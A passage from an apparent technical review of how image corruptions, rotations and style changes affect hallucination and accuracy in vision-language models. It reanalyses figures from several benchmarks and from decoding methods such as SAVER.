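$$RCE = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{clean}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{corrupted}}}{VG} \times 100\%$$

Molmo2-8B, for example, answers 88.4% of MMBench questions correctly with clean pictures and 40.0% with none, so its visual gain is 48.4 points. The strongest upsampling lowers its accuracy by 33.9 points, to 54.5%. The relative corruption error is therefore 33.9/48.4, or 70%, which means the damaged pictures help the model less than a third as much as the clean ones. At a relative corruption error of 100%, the model would do no better than with no picture.

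Here are some average losses on MMBench for the nine models that answer directly:

| Alteration | Average loss in points |
|---|---|
| Upsampling, strongest | 30.7 |
| Elastic distortion, strongest | 25.3 |
| Upside-down flip | 10.3 |
| Inverted colours | 10.1 |
| Glass blur, mildest | 8.1 |
| Mirror image | 6.9 |
| Greyscale | 3.2 |
| Darkening, strongest | 1.6 |

How much a corruption lowers scores has little to do with how bad the picture looks. The strongest darkening multiplies every pixel value by 0.1, which leaves a nearly black picture but lowers scores by only 1.6 points. Mild glass blur makes the picture look like a slightly poor photograph, yet lowers scores five times as much. JPEG compression at quality 20, which produces visible blocks, lowered scores by 0.3 points for the Qwen models and 0.6 for the InternVL models.

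A separate breakdown lists a 4.0-point loss for the Qwen models under the strongest darkening. That figure can't be right, because only about 3% of their answers changed from correct to wrong.

Longer reasoning did not protect the models. Averaged over all 133 settings on MMBench, the thinking version of Qwen3-VL-4B lost 1.8 points and the ordinary version about 1.9. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the thinking version lost 3.0 points and the ordinary version about 2.5.

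Several of the large losses may come from the test design rather than the models' perception. Saxena and colleagues keep the questions and answer options the same for every alteration, but some alterations change the correct answer. A cup to the left of a plate is to its right in the mirror image, so a model that describes the mirrored picture accurately is marked wrong. Inverting colours causes the same problem for questions about colour. Average losses were largest for questions about image style and attribute comparison, and both categories plausibly include questions whose correct answers change.

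Glass blur did more harm at its mildest setting than at its strongest (7.0 points against 4.1 for the Qwen models, and 9.8 against 7.1 for InternVL), which may partly reflect how the program sets the blur's strength. The only setting listed for this corruption is the width of the blur. If the program moves pixels by the same distance each time, a wider blur would smooth over the scrambled edges, and the "mild" version would have the most jagged outlines. The comparison would then be weaker evidence about mild damage in general than Saxena and colleagues suggest. Still, the mildest setting does look mild to a person, so the gap between human and machine vision remains.

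Upsampling caused the largest loss, which is also the least well explained. Saxena and colleagues enlarged images by factors of 1.5, 3 and 6, and they attribute the damage to interpolation, the process that fills in the new pixels. But enlargement alone should preserve nearly everything in the picture. If the program also cropped the enlarged picture back to its original size, most of the scene would disappear and a loss of 30 points would be unsurprising. The published settings do not show whether it did. Elastic distortion, which caused losses of up to 28.8 points, is better evidence that models are sensitive to changes in shape.

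### Rotated pictures and relations between objects

Recognising a cup and a plate is easier than saying which one stands on the other. Relations also seem to be a weak point of damaged pictures. Shin, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Relations Break*, tested three commercial models on relation questions from three benchmarks, with the pictures upright and turned clockwise by 90 degrees:

| Accuracy in %, upright → rotated | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
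|---|---|---|---|
| Reefknot, yes or no | 76.6 → 73.0 | 75.4 → 71.7 | 72.3 → 65.2 |
| Reefknot, multiple choice | 88.5 → 82.6 | 86.1 → 80.9 | 80.1 → 73.3 |
| R-Bench, yes or no | 80.2 → 78.5 | 76.0 → 48.9 | 79.7 → 72.7 |
| MMRel, yes or no | 89.8 → 58.8 | 90.9 → 53.3 | 64.0 → 30.5 |

Shin and colleagues count wrong answers as relation hallucinations, so this test measures hallucination more directly than general accuracy does. The losses on MMRel are very large, but the answer key stays the same when the picture is rotated. An object that was to the left of another is now above it, and a model that answers "no" to "Is it on the left?" is marked wrong for describing the picture as shown. Shin and colleagues reply that people mentally turn the picture upright and would still give the original answer. That is reasonable for a photograph of a street, where gravity shows which way is up, but less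 so for a question that can just as well refer to the picture as shown. Claude scored 30.5%, while random guessing on yes-or-no questions would score about 50%, which suggests that lost information is not the only cause.

The damage from rotation was easy to repair. Shin and colleagues used a small separate program to detect the picture's orientation and turn it upright, which it did correctly more than 99% of the time. On Reefknot, this brought GPT-5.1's accuracy back to within half a point of its score on upright pictures. Telling GPT-5.1 in the prompt that the picture was rotated hardly helped.

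The tests of noise and similar corruptions covered only GPT-5.1, mostly at level 2 of 5. On Reefknot's multiple-choice questions about visible arrangement, accuracy fell from 74.1% to 62.2% with Gaussian blur, 64.8% with impulse noise, 63.5% with pixelation and 63.7% with altered saturation. Accuracy on the yes-or-no versions fell by only 2 to 3 points. On MMRel, the four corruptions lowered accuracy by 2.5 to 4.3 points.

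The paper reports accuracy losses of 9 to 12 points on R-Bench, but it appears to have calculated them from MMRel's clean score of 89.83% instead of R-Bench's own, 80.15%. Compared with R-Bench's clean score, blur, impulse noise and pixelation raised accuracy by less than a point, and saturation lowered it by about two. The paper's claim that noise causes large, persistent losses on R-Bench therefore does not hold. Neither does its finding that denoising fails to recover those losses, because there was almost no loss to recover.

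### Why averages are small and some effects large

The measured effect depends partly on which corruptions a benchmark includes. In VLM-RobustBench, 304 of the 378 combinations of model and mild corruption lower the MMBench score by at most one point, and only two lower it by more than ten. At the highest strength, 38 combinations lower it by more than ten points. The average loss across all 133 settings and nine models is about 2.5 points, but the largest single loss is 33.9. A benchmark that uses only noise, JPEG compression and ordinary blur will miss most of the settings that cause the largest losses. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) describes models as fairly robust to many common corruptions, presumably because the training data contain so many of them, so it concentrates on more harmful types. Dysca instead excludes corruptions that make the answer hard for people to see.

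The choice of questions matters as much. Many questions have answers so obvious, or so easy to guess, that moderate damage never changes the reply. Sui, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Corruption Robustness of LVLMs*, built Bench-C to leave such questions out. They started with about 4,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks and gave them to three small models with 19 corruptions at five levels each. For every question, model and corruption, they measured how much the answer varied across the five levels:

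$$G = \frac{1 - \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k^2}{1 - 1/K}$$

$K$ is the number of options and $\pi_k$ is the share of levels at which the model chose option $k$. A model that always gives the same answer scores 0. If it chooses A at three levels and B at two, with four options available, the score is (1 − 0.36 − 0.16)/0.75 = 0.64. Sui and colleagues averaged this score over models and corruptions and found that the original questions' scores cluster near zero. They removed the questions that scored exactly zero and selected from the rest for variation and diversity of content. That left 849 questions and 80,655 damaged versions.

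On this set, corruption lowered the scores of 13 other models by between 4.0 and 11.5 points on average, well above the losses in SHALE and Dysca. These figures give extra weight to the questions with the most variation, so they reflect sensitive questions and are a poor guide to how often an ordinary user would notice a difference. Bench-C, too, measures accuracy rather than hallucination. Blur and elastic distortion did the most harm, strong noise did nearly as much, and changes in brightness or fog did comparatively little. This agrees with VLM-RobustBench, although the two benchmarks use different questions and mostly different models.

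Sui and colleagues also conclude that more accurate models are more fragile, but this may depend on how fragility is measured. Qwen2.5-VL-7B had the highest clean accuracy, 66.7%, and lost the most, 11.5 points, whereas Emu3-Chat scored 35.2% and lost only 4.1. But a model that is already close to guessing can't lose much more accuracy. If guessing scores 25%, as it would with four options per question, Qwen lost 28% of its advantage over guessing and Emu3-Chat lost 40%, which makes the weaker model more fragile by this measure.

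Mild damage sometimes appears to help. Slight spatter raised the accuracy of Idefics3, another open model, from 56.0% to 56.7%. Sui and colleagues also measured each answer's calibration error, which they define as its distance from ideal confidence, so an answer given with 90% confidence has an error of 0.1 if it is right and 0.9 if it is wrong. In every case where mild damage raised accuracy, their combined score for confidence and calibration still got worse. The gains are probably chance changes in unstable answers. Across all the corruptions, average calibration error rose for all 13 models. For Qwen2.5-VL it rose from 0.324 to 0.433, because the model became less confident but not by enough to match its lower accuracy.

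How much a corruption lowers accuracy depends on what the question asks about. Usama and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5 on 5,000 questions about text in pictures and 12,578 questions about objects and their positions. On clean images, its accuracy was 57.5% on the text questions and 62.5% on the object questions. With the strongest glass blur, accuracy fell only to 56% on the text questions but dropped below 50% on the object questions. Frost also reduced accuracy more on the object questions, while snow was particularly harmful on the text questions.

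Damaging the picture can't do much harm on questions that depend less on it. The nine models in VLM-RobustBench have an average visual gain of 46.7 points on MMBench and 11.9 on MMMU-Pro. Mild glass blur lowered their scores by 8.1 points on MMBench and 5.5 on MMMU-Pro, so the MMMU-Pro loss is smaller in points but larger as a share of the visual gain. This relative error is unreliable when the gain is very small. For Qwen3-VL-4B, the visual gain on MMMU-Pro is 7.1 points, so a loss of 7.4 points gives a relative error of 104%. With 532 questions, chance could shift both the gain and the loss by a couple of points.

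The encoder offers a possible explanation for the sensitivity to shape. The learned matrix that a vision transformer applies to each patch has separate weights for each pixel position. Darkening multiplies every value by the same factor, so it does the same to the result of that first step:

$$W_{\text{patch}} \cdot \text{vec}(0.1\, I_j) = 0.1 \cdot W_{\text{patch}} \cdot \text{vec}(I_j)$$

The usual adjustment of pixel values before this step adds a constant offset but preserves the pattern within the patch. A person sees an almost black picture, but the encoder still receives about 26 brightness levels per colour, with every outline in its original place. Glass blur and elastic distortion, by contrast, move pixels to positions with different weights, which simple rescaling cannot undo.

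Saxena and colleagues propose a similar explanation, but they tested only the models' answers, not the encoders' features. The explanation also can't be complete. The strongest shot noise leaves every outline in place, yet Gemma 3 lost 12.9 points under it, the InternVL models 12.4 and the Qwen models 5.1. All of these models divide pictures into patches, so training or later processing must account for some of the difference.

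Usama and colleagues argue instead that the attention layers of a transformer act as weighted averages, which favour coarse structure over fine detail. If so, impulse noise should do more harm than speckle noise, because it adds sharp, isolated points while speckle noise mostly preserves coarse structure. Their results matched this prediction. But the strongest defocus blur still lowered scores by about seven points on both tests, even though blur mainly removes fine detail, which the model should use less on this account. Their evidence comes from a single model and is limited to its answers.

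### Errors that persist after the picture clears

The tests so far treat each picture separately, but a camera on a car or a robot produces a stream, in which a good frame soon follows a bad one. *DIQ-H* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a mistake made on the bad frame persists. In the paper's illustration, blur makes a model describe a red car as a blue truck, and it keeps doing so after the picture is sharp again. The earlier reply stays in the conversation, so the model bases its next answer on the mistaken description as well as the clean frame.

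The benchmark has more than 500 video sequences with questions at successive frames. The damage includes motion blur, sensor noise and video compression, and it occurs early in a sequence, late or at intervals. Lin and colleagues report three scores. The hallucination rate is the share of replies that are not factually supported, the recovery rate is the share of initial mistakes the model later corrects, and temporal consistency is the share of replies that get the order of events right.

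The 16 models date from around 2024. Hallucination rates ranged from 15.2% for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 31.4% for Phi-3-Vision. GPT-4o corrected 78.5% of its mistakes, the best result, and Phi-3-Vision corrected 38.9%. Lin and colleagues also report LLaVA-7B's rate on undamaged sequences, which was 16.9%, compared with 27.5% on damaged ones. That increase of 10.6 percentage points is far larger than the average effect of corruption on single images in SHALE.

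The ranking is less certain than the figures suggest, because the models did not necessarily see the same damage. The program sets the strength for each frame from the model's performance on the previous one:

$$\lambda_t = \alpha \cdot \text{accuracy}_{t-1} + \beta \cdot \text{hallucination rate}_{t-1}$$

A model gets a harder picture next if it either does well or hallucinates a lot. A small model, Qwen-VL-7B, produces much of the answer key by labeling the frames. A filter accepts only the labels that stay stable when the program disturbs the input, but those labels can still be wrong.

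The recovery rate also combines two kinds of failure. A model may repeat "blue truck" because of its earlier reply, or because it would have misread the clean frame anyway. Separating the two would require a second run in which the model sees the clean frame without the damaged ones before it.

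## What changing the visual style does to answers

Blur and noise make a picture harder for both people and models to interpret, but a change of style rarely bothers people, who can find the dog in a cartoon or a sketch about as easily as in a photograph. In SHALE, style changes had little effect on models either, lowering their scores by less than 3 points on average even in the generative test. The effect was much larger in a test built from real photographs.

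### The same photographs in five styles

*SAVER* (Li, Kong and colleagues, 2025) used InstantStyle, a style-transfer model, to redraw each of a set of MSCOCO photographs as a cartoon, a game scene, graffiti, a painting and a sketch. Each photograph contained at least five labelled objects. The researchers checked the pairs by hand and removed poor ones, so that the same list of objects could serve as the answer key for every version. The set has 1,800 images, with 300 originals and 300 in each style.

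Thirteen models, all from 2024 or earlier, described each image in detail, and Li and colleagues scored the captions with CHAIR. In this test, Style-CHAIR, lower percentages are better. The averages below are calculated from the results for the individual models:

| | Photograph | Cartoon | Game | Graffiti | Painting | Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHAIR_s, 13 models | 24.7 | 36.5 | 30.2 | 32.6 | 31.2 | 30.5 |
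| CHAIR_s, LLaVA-1.5 | 26.7 | 43.3 | 31.7 | 37.7 | 34.7 | 37.7 |
| CHAIR_s, GPT-4o | 16.7 | 29.0 | 23.0 | 21.3 | 20.0 | 17.7 |
| CHAIR_s, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 18.3 | 25.3 | 14.3 | 18.7 | 19.3 | 13.3 |
| CHAIR_i, 13 models | 6.9 | 12.5 | 9.7 | 12.6 | 10.9 | 10.3 |

CHAIR_i, the share of mentioned objects that are hallucinated, rose for every model in every style. CHAIR_s, the share of captions with at least one hallucinated object, rose in 62 of the 65 combinations of model and style. The exceptions were Gemini 1.5 Pro on game scenes and sketches, and Phi-3-Vision on graffiti.

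Gemini's CHAIR_s was lower on game scenes and sketches than on photographs, but its CHAIR_i was higher on both, so the lower CHAIR_s probably doesn't reflect better recognition. CHAIR_s can fall while CHAIR_i rises if a model names fewer objects per caption, because fewer captions then contain a mistake even though each object is more likely to be wrong. If each faulty caption contains one hallucinated object, Gemini named about three objects per photograph (0.183/0.062) but fewer than two per game scene (0.143/0.079).

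When Li and colleagues also asked for one-sentence captions, LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR_s was 5.7% on photographs and between 13.0% and 19.3% on the five styles. A single sentence mostly names the main objects, so the errors aren't limited to background objects such as cups and chairs. With this prompt, Gemini scored slightly worse on game scenes and sketches than on photographs, as most other models did.

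Style-POPE asks POPE's yes-or-no questions about the same images. Li and colleagues report that ten models did better on photographs than on the stylised versions. They give exact figures only for three models running special decoding methods, including their own, SAVER, which changes how a model picks its next word. The accuracy and recall under SAVER show which kind of error increased. These are the error rates in percent when the absent objects are chosen at random:

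| | Photograph | Cartoon | Game | Graffiti | Painting | Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, present objects missed | 7.2 | 11.9 | 12.3 | 12.6 | 14.4 | 12.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5, absent objects confirmed | 16.4 | 24.7 | 21.9 | 23.8 | 19.0 | 19.3 |
| InstructBLIP, present objects missed | 17.0 | 13.0 | 13.6 | 12.7 | 16.2 | 18.6 |
| InstructBLIP, absent objects confirmed | 9.2 | 22.2 | 21.2 | 20.9 | 15.2 | 10.8 |

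LLaVA-1.5 missed more objects that were present and confirmed more that were absent. InstructBLIP said "yes" more often in every style except sketch, so it missed fewer objects but confirmed up to 2.4 times as many absent ones.

### Errors from the style and errors from the redrawing

A style-transfer model can make mistakes, such as smearing a fork beyond recognition or painting a second person into the background. A vision-language model that correctly mentions the second person is then penalised, because the answer key describes the original photograph.

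Li and colleagues tested whether damage from style transfer explained all the errors by using another style-transfer model to turn 50 stylised images, apparently ten per style, back into photographs. A second transfer cannot recover lost detail and may add new faults, so it should not help if damage from the first is the only problem. CHAIR_s fell from 46% to 34%, which suggests that the style itself causes some of the errors.

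The evidence is weak, though, because the drop amounts to six captions out of 50, which could easily be chance, and CHAIR_i fell only from 14.9% to 14.3%. Sketches improved by no more than a tenth of a point on either measure. The second model may also have repaired some damage by redrawing a smear as a plausible fork. Measuring the damage itself would require comparing the converted pictures with the 50 original photographs, but the paper gives no separate scores for the originals.

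Generated images can raise hallucination scores even when they are in an ordinary photographic style. In *AIGCs Confuse AI Too*, Gao, Lin and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4V to describe photographs and GPT-3.5 to correct the descriptions with the help of human labels. Stable Diffusion 1.5 then generated several pictures from each description, and automatic filters selected the one closest to the original. On AMBER, another hallucination benchmark, LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR score rose from 7.2% on the real photographs to 12.1% on the generated ones. In Style-CHAIR, changing the style raised the same model's CHAIR_i from 6.8% to between 9.1% and 12.0%, so regeneration alone can have as large an effect as a new style.

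Some of that effect may come from objects that the generator left out. On POPE's random split, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy fell from 90.0% on the real photographs to 84.4% on the generated ones. Its accuracy and share of "yes" answers imply that it missed 8.8% of the listed objects in the real photographs and 20.5% in the generated ones, while it wrongly answered "yes" for about 11% of the absent objects in both. If a listed object is missing from the generated picture, the correct answer "no" counts as a miss. Gao and colleagues used a segmentation program to reject pictures with missing or extra objects, but such a program can fail to detect small ones.

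InstantStyle probably preserves more than this, because it works from the photograph instead of a description. But Style-CHAIR still compares real photographs with machine-made pictures, so its results combine the effects of style and redrawing. The reversal control avoids this problem because both of its sets of pictures are machine-made, but it is too small to show how much of the increase is due to style.

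### Why SHALE found a smaller effect

Style changes lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's score by only 2.2 points in SHALE's generative test but raised its CHAIR_s by an average of 10.3 points in Style-CHAIR. Several differences between the tests tend to make the change larger in Style-CHAIR.

SHALE's unstyled pictures are also generated, so if models do worse on generated pictures in general, this lowers both scores and cancels out in the difference between them. The styled pictures are generated from a sentence, not by restyling an existing picture. The generator can place a brown bear wherever it looks clear in watercolour, whereas InstantStyle has to fit a photograph's small and overlapping objects into the new style. Yan and colleagues also filter their pictures by whether vision-language models can match them to the description. If they applied this filter to the styled pictures, it would have flagged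 many of those that models have trouble interpreting.

The scenes also differ in how many objects they contain. SHALE's templates usually produce one or two, which Yan and colleagues acknowledge limits the benchmark to fairly basic scenes. Every photograph in Style-CHAIR has at least five labelled objects, so a model has more objects to confuse or omit.

Finally, a long caption gives a model many chances to make a mistake, while a question about the bear's colour gives it one. If a caption mentions $m$ objects and each is hallucinated with probability $q$, independently of the others, then

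$$\text{CHAIR}_s = 1 - (1 - q)^m$$

When a caption names five objects, raising the per-object hallucination rate $q$ from 7% to 11% raises CHAIR_s, the share of captions with at least one hallucinated object, from 30% to 44%. SHALE's generative test dilutes this effect by mixing captions with questions about a single fact. Its discriminative test, where changing the style lowered scores by less than a point, has no captions.

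Both results can be correct. Asking a model about one prominent object in a drawing is closer to SHALE's conditions, while a blind user's request for a full description of a busy illustration is closer to Style-CHAIR's.

### Paintings, sketches and tattoos made by people

Art made by people avoids the faults of style-transfer models. For *BenchLMM*, Cai, Song and colleagues (2023) collected 100 images each of cartoons, handmade objects, paintings, sketches and tattoos, and wrote questions about them. ChatGPT graded each answer from 0 to 1 by how close it was to the correct one. All ten models did worse on the art than on photographs, with average losses between 7.8 and 30.9 points. GPT-4V fell from 81.5 to 62.6.

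These scores measure overall accuracy, not hallucination specifically. In one example, GPT-4V and LLaVA-1.5 both counted five elephants in a painting of seven. The art and the photographs also differ in their scenes and questions, so some of the drop in scores may reflect harder questions.

To keep the content more constant, Cai and colleagues used DALL-E 3, an image generator, to redraw their photographs in the five styles. They tested two models on the results:

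| Score out of 100 | Photograph | Cartoon | Handmade | Painting | Sketch | Tattoo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 74.6 | 62.1 | 61.1 | 52.4 | 68.8 | 41.2 |
| InstructBLIP-13B | 72.7 | 69.3 | 70.8 | 61.3 | 53.8 | 65.0 |

Sketches were the easiest style for LLaVA-1.5 and the hardest for InstructBLIP. Both models use the same language model, Vicuna-13B, but they have different encoders, connectors and training data. How hard a style is therefore depends on the model, and a ranking of styles from one model may not hold for another. But the pictures are machine-made, so the objection based on Gao and colleagues' results applies here too.

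Cai and colleagues recovered part of the loss simply by telling the models to determine the style of the image before answering. LLaVA-1.5-13B gained 5.8 points on the human-made art and InstructBLIP-13B gained 3.6. On the redrawn photographs, they gained 3.7 and 3.2 points. The prompt resembles the reminder that helped GPT-4V on blurred pictures in Hallu-PI. In both cases, the scores don't show whether the prompt helps just as much on ordinary photographs.

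Newer models have had less testing of this kind. *Semantic Similarity is a Spurious Measure of Comic Understanding* (2026) describes a preliminary benchmark for comics and manga, aimed at readers who are blind or visually impaired, and sorts models' hallucinations into types. Comics have no photographic originals, so testing on them can't show how much of the error is due to style.

### Recognising objects by texture or by shape

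Restyling a photo as a painting replaces the textures of fur, wood grain and skin with brushstrokes but leaves most outlines roughly in place. A model that recognises a cat by its fur should therefore have more trouble with a painted cat than one that recognises it by its outline.

The usual test for this is the cue-conflict test, which uses pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, gave about 1,200 such pictures to a range of vision-language models. They calculated each model's shape bias:

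$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{\text{answers naming the shape}}{\text{answers naming the shape} + \text{answers naming the texture}}$$

When an image combines the shape of one object with the texture of another, people have a shape bias of 96%. ResNet-50, an older image classifier, has 22%, and CLIP ViT-L, the encoder in LLaVA, has about 60%. The vision-language models scored between 53% and 74% on multiple-choice questions, with an average of 62%, and averaged 64% in short captions. They go by shape more often than older classifiers do, but follow texture far more often than people. If a model called the elephant-skinned cat an elephant, CHAIR would count the elephant as a hallucination.

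Much of this preference seems to come from the encoder. LLaVA-1.5-7B's shape bias was within 1.5 points of its encoder's, which was not a statistically significant difference. Later parts of the model can still change it, since InstructBLIP with Vicuna-7B was 7.4 points above its encoder and Emu2-Chat was 9.5 points below. Gavrikov and colleagues could shift one model's shape bias between 49% and 72% by rewording the prompt, with little change in accuracy. Language during training may also matter, since image classifiers trained with guidance from language in *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) relied more on shape than standard ones did.

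The cue-conflict test has serious weaknesses. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, point out that a model that names the shape in 8% of its answers and the texture in 2% gets the same shape bias as one that names them in 80% and 20%. They also found that one cue often obscures the other. In one picture, a keyboard covered in elephant skin no longer looks like a keyboard. When people tried to name the textures, their agreement was only 0.29, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) adds that the "texture" in these pictures often includes colour and pieces of outline. The exact percentages therefore mean little, although the gap between people and models is large.

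A model can favor shape cues and still be poor at recognizing shapes. According to *Shape and Texture Recognition in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025), leading models often fail to match two copies of the same shape when the copies differ in orientation, texture or background. They do much better when the shape belongs to a familiar object such as a bird or a car.

Missing texture probably explains some of the misnamed objects in stylised pictures, but not all the results. If it were the main problem, sketches should cause more hallucination than cartoons, because a sketch has almost no natural texture or colour. In Style-CHAIR, cartoons caused more hallucination than sketches in 11 of the 13 models. Cartoons often distort proportions, so changes in shape may matter at least as much as missing texture.

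### SAVER: using an earlier layer to correct the answer

Li and colleagues also propose SAVER (Style-Aware Visual Early Revision), a way to reduce these errors without retraining the model. Normally, only the output of the language model's last layer determines the next word. A matrix $W_U$ converts that output into a score, called a logit, for every word in the vocabulary. SAVER also applies $W_U$ to the outputs of earlier layers.

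The first step measures how strongly the image supports a word. At layer $l$, SAVER looks at the $P$ positions that hold visual tokens, converts the logits there into probabilities, and adds up the probabilities of word $c$:

$$\text{SAS}_l(c) = \sum_{p=1}^{P} \text{softmax}\big(Z_{l,p}\big)_c, \qquad Z_{l,p} = W_U h_{l,p}$$

Here $h_{l,p}$ is the layer's output at position $p$, and SAS stands for style-aware score. In yes-or-no tests with MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP, Li and colleagues found higher scores for objects in the picture than for absent ones, especially in early layers.

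The second step chooses a layer. SAVER collects the most likely next words according to the last layer, at most 20 in the recommended setting, as the candidate set $C_t$. It then picks the layer where any of these candidates has the highest score:

$$l^* = \arg\max_{l} \, \max_{c \in C_t} \text{SAS}_l(c), \qquad \gamma = \max_{c \in C_t} \text{SAS}_{l^*}(c)$$

The third step adds that layer's logits for the next word, $z_t^{l^*}$, to those of the last layer, $z_t^N$:

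$$\hat{z}_t = z_t^N + \alpha \cdot \gamma \cdot \big(z_t^{l^*} \odot m_t\big)$$

The mask $m_t$ limits the change to the candidates, and $\alpha$ sets its overall strength. Suppose the last layer gives "dog" 5.2 and "cat" 5.0, and the chosen layer gives "dog" 2 and "cat" 4. With $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, "dog" rises to 5.8 and "cat" to 6.2, so the model writes "cat".

Li and colleagues state that $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1, but a sum over hundreds of positions can exceed 1, so their program presumably averages or rescales it. $\gamma$ is the same for every candidate word, so the style-aware score determines which layer to use and how much weight it gets, but doesn't directly favour the word with the most support in the image. The procedure also doesn't detect style, so it works the same way on photographs and cartoons.

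Li and colleagues compared SAVER with several earlier methods. DeCo also adds logits from an earlier layer but chooses the layer differently, and DoLa contrasts the last layer with earlier ones. The table gives the average CHAIR_s over photographs and all five styles, in percent. The last column uses one setting for all models, the one that Li and colleagues recommend in their discussion of settings:

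| | Ordinary decoding | DoLa | DeCo | SAVER, as published | SAVER, one setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 35.2 | 44.0 | 28.1 | 27.3 | 28.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 35.3 | 43.4 | 29.6 | 30.0 | 31.1 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 33.9 | 35.2 | 29.4 | 27.3 | 29.8 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 23.9 | 19.7 | 24.6 | 20.0 | – |

SAVER clearly improves on ordinary decoding, by 4 to 8 points. Its advantage over earlier methods is much less certain, because DeCo did slightly better on LLaVA-1.5 and DoLa did slightly better on LLaVA-1.6. On cartoons, SAVER raised LLaVA-1.6's CHAIR_s from 27.0% to 31.7%, the worst result of any method tested.

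SAVER's published scores for the first three models also match three different settings in the paper's tuning experiments, which used the same images, while the earlier methods ran with their recommended settings. With one setting for all three models, SAVER does no better than DeCo on any of them, so its published lead may come from tuning on the test images. When Li and colleagues raised LLaVA-1.5's output limit from 64 to 512 tokens, SAVER did beat DeCo, by 35.1% to 37.5%.

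SAVER also helps on photographs. For MiniGPT-4, it lowered CHAIR_s by 7.0 points on photographs and by an average of 6.5 on the five styles. For LLaVA-1.5, the reduction was 0.7 points on photographs and 6.3 on the styles. The "early" layers in SAVER's name are fairly late, since the standard version chooses among layers 20 to 29 of a language model that typically has 32. When Li and colleagues took the candidates from the first 20 layers instead, CHAIR_s was about 3 to 5 points higher under the shared setting.

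On Style-POPE, SAVER's average F1 was 79.1 for LLaVA-1.5 and 76.8 for InstructBLIP, compared with 76.2 for both models under DeCo. The published figures omit ordinary decoding, so they don't show whether SAVER improves yes-or-no answers. SAVER can also make captions less complete or less accurate in other ways, which CHAIR would not detect. On photographs, LLaVA-1.5's score on METEOR, which compares a caption with captions written by people, fell from 23.0 to 20.9.

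## How lost visual evidence turns into invented content

When blur or a new style removes detail from a picture, a model often names a specific object instead of giving a vaguer reply or saying that it can't tell. The usual explanation is that when the image provides less information, the model's choice of each word depends more on its language prior, meaning which words it has learned to expect from text.

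### How a likely word overtakes the right one

Let $v$ be the clean image, $v'$ a noised copy, $x$ the question and $y_{<t}$ the words written so far. The model then has two distributions for the next token, $p(y_t \mid v, x, y_{<t})$ and $p(y_t \mid v', x, y_{<t})$. A simplified version of the hypothesis splits each word's logit, its score before the softmax, into two parts:

$$z(y) = \text{prior}(y) + \lambda \cdot \text{evidence}(y)$$

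Here $\lambda$ is 1 for the clean image and 0 for an image with no usable information. Real networks don't keep the two parts separate, but the sum is enough to show the effect. Take the toy bear on the couch again, and suppose the reply so far is "On the couch there is a". The prior is 3 for "cat" and 1 for "bear", since cats are more common on couches. The image adds 4 for "bear" and nothing for "cat". With only these two words to choose from:

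| $\lambda$ | Logit of "bear" | Logit of "cat" | Probability of "bear" | Probability of "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (clean) | 5 | 3 | 88% | 12% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.25 | 2 | 3 | 27% | 73% |
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 12% | 88% |

The logit of "cat" never changes. The cat wins because the support for the bear has gone.

### Noise added on purpose

Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*, tested the idea by adding random noise in many small steps, which amounts to

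$$v' = \sqrt{\bar\alpha}\, v + \sqrt{1 - \bar\alpha}\, \epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is Gaussian noise and $\bar\alpha$ falls from 1 towards 0 as the steps accumulate. One of their pictures shows a black banana among other fruit. As the noise increased, the probability of "black" fell and the model came to favour "yellow" and "green". On MSCOCO photographs, noise made models more likely to invent objects that are common in the collection, and objects that often appear with the ones in the picture.

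The language prior can also affect the output when the image is blank. Ma, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Watch Closely*, gave a model a blank image and changed the opening of the reply from "In this picture," to "On the road,", which substantially raised the logit of "car". Across three real pictures, the logit fell roughly in proportion to the size of the car. This small demonstration shows the effects of both the language prior and the visual evidence.

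The image also seems to matter less as a reply gets longer. *What Do Hallucinations Reveal About Multimodal Reasoning?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran models twice, once normally and once with the visual features set to zero, and compared each token's log-probability between the two runs. For LLaVA-1.5, the average difference fell from 0.39 in the first half of a caption to 0.07 in the second. For Shikra, another open model, it fell from 1.13 to 0.41. *When Images Speak Louder* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also found that the share of attention on visual tokens shrinks as the reply grows.

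Shen, Wu and Rajan (2026), in *Reducing Object Hallucination in LVLMs via Emphasizing Image-Negative Tokens*, turned the comparison into a score for every word. They call it visual dependence:

$$d(y_t) = \frac{p(y_t \mid v, y_{<t}) - p(y_t \mid v', y_{<t})}{\max\big[p(y_t \mid v, y_{<t}),\; p(y_t \mid v', y_{<t})\big]}$$

The noised image $v'$ is at step 900 of 1,000, so very little of the picture remains. A token is image-positive if its score is at least 0.25, image-negative if it is below −0.25, and image-invariant otherwise. A token whose probability falls from 0.8 to 0.2 scores 0.75, while one that falls from 0.90 to 0.85 scores 0.06.

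When LLaVA-1.5 described 500 photographs, most of the objects it named, real or hallucinated, were image-invariant. About 95% of the hallucinations were within three tokens of an image-invariant token, while only about half were that close to an image-positive one. Shen and colleagues conclude that these errors come mainly from language generation rather than poor vision.

That conclusion is stronger than the data support. Most tokens are image-invariant, so almost any word in a caption has an image-invariant token within three tokens of it, and the count would probably be similar for correctly named objects. In both runs, the model also predicts each token from the same preceding words. Once it has written "Nintendo", it can predict "Wii" without the image, but the image may well have led it to write "Nintendo".

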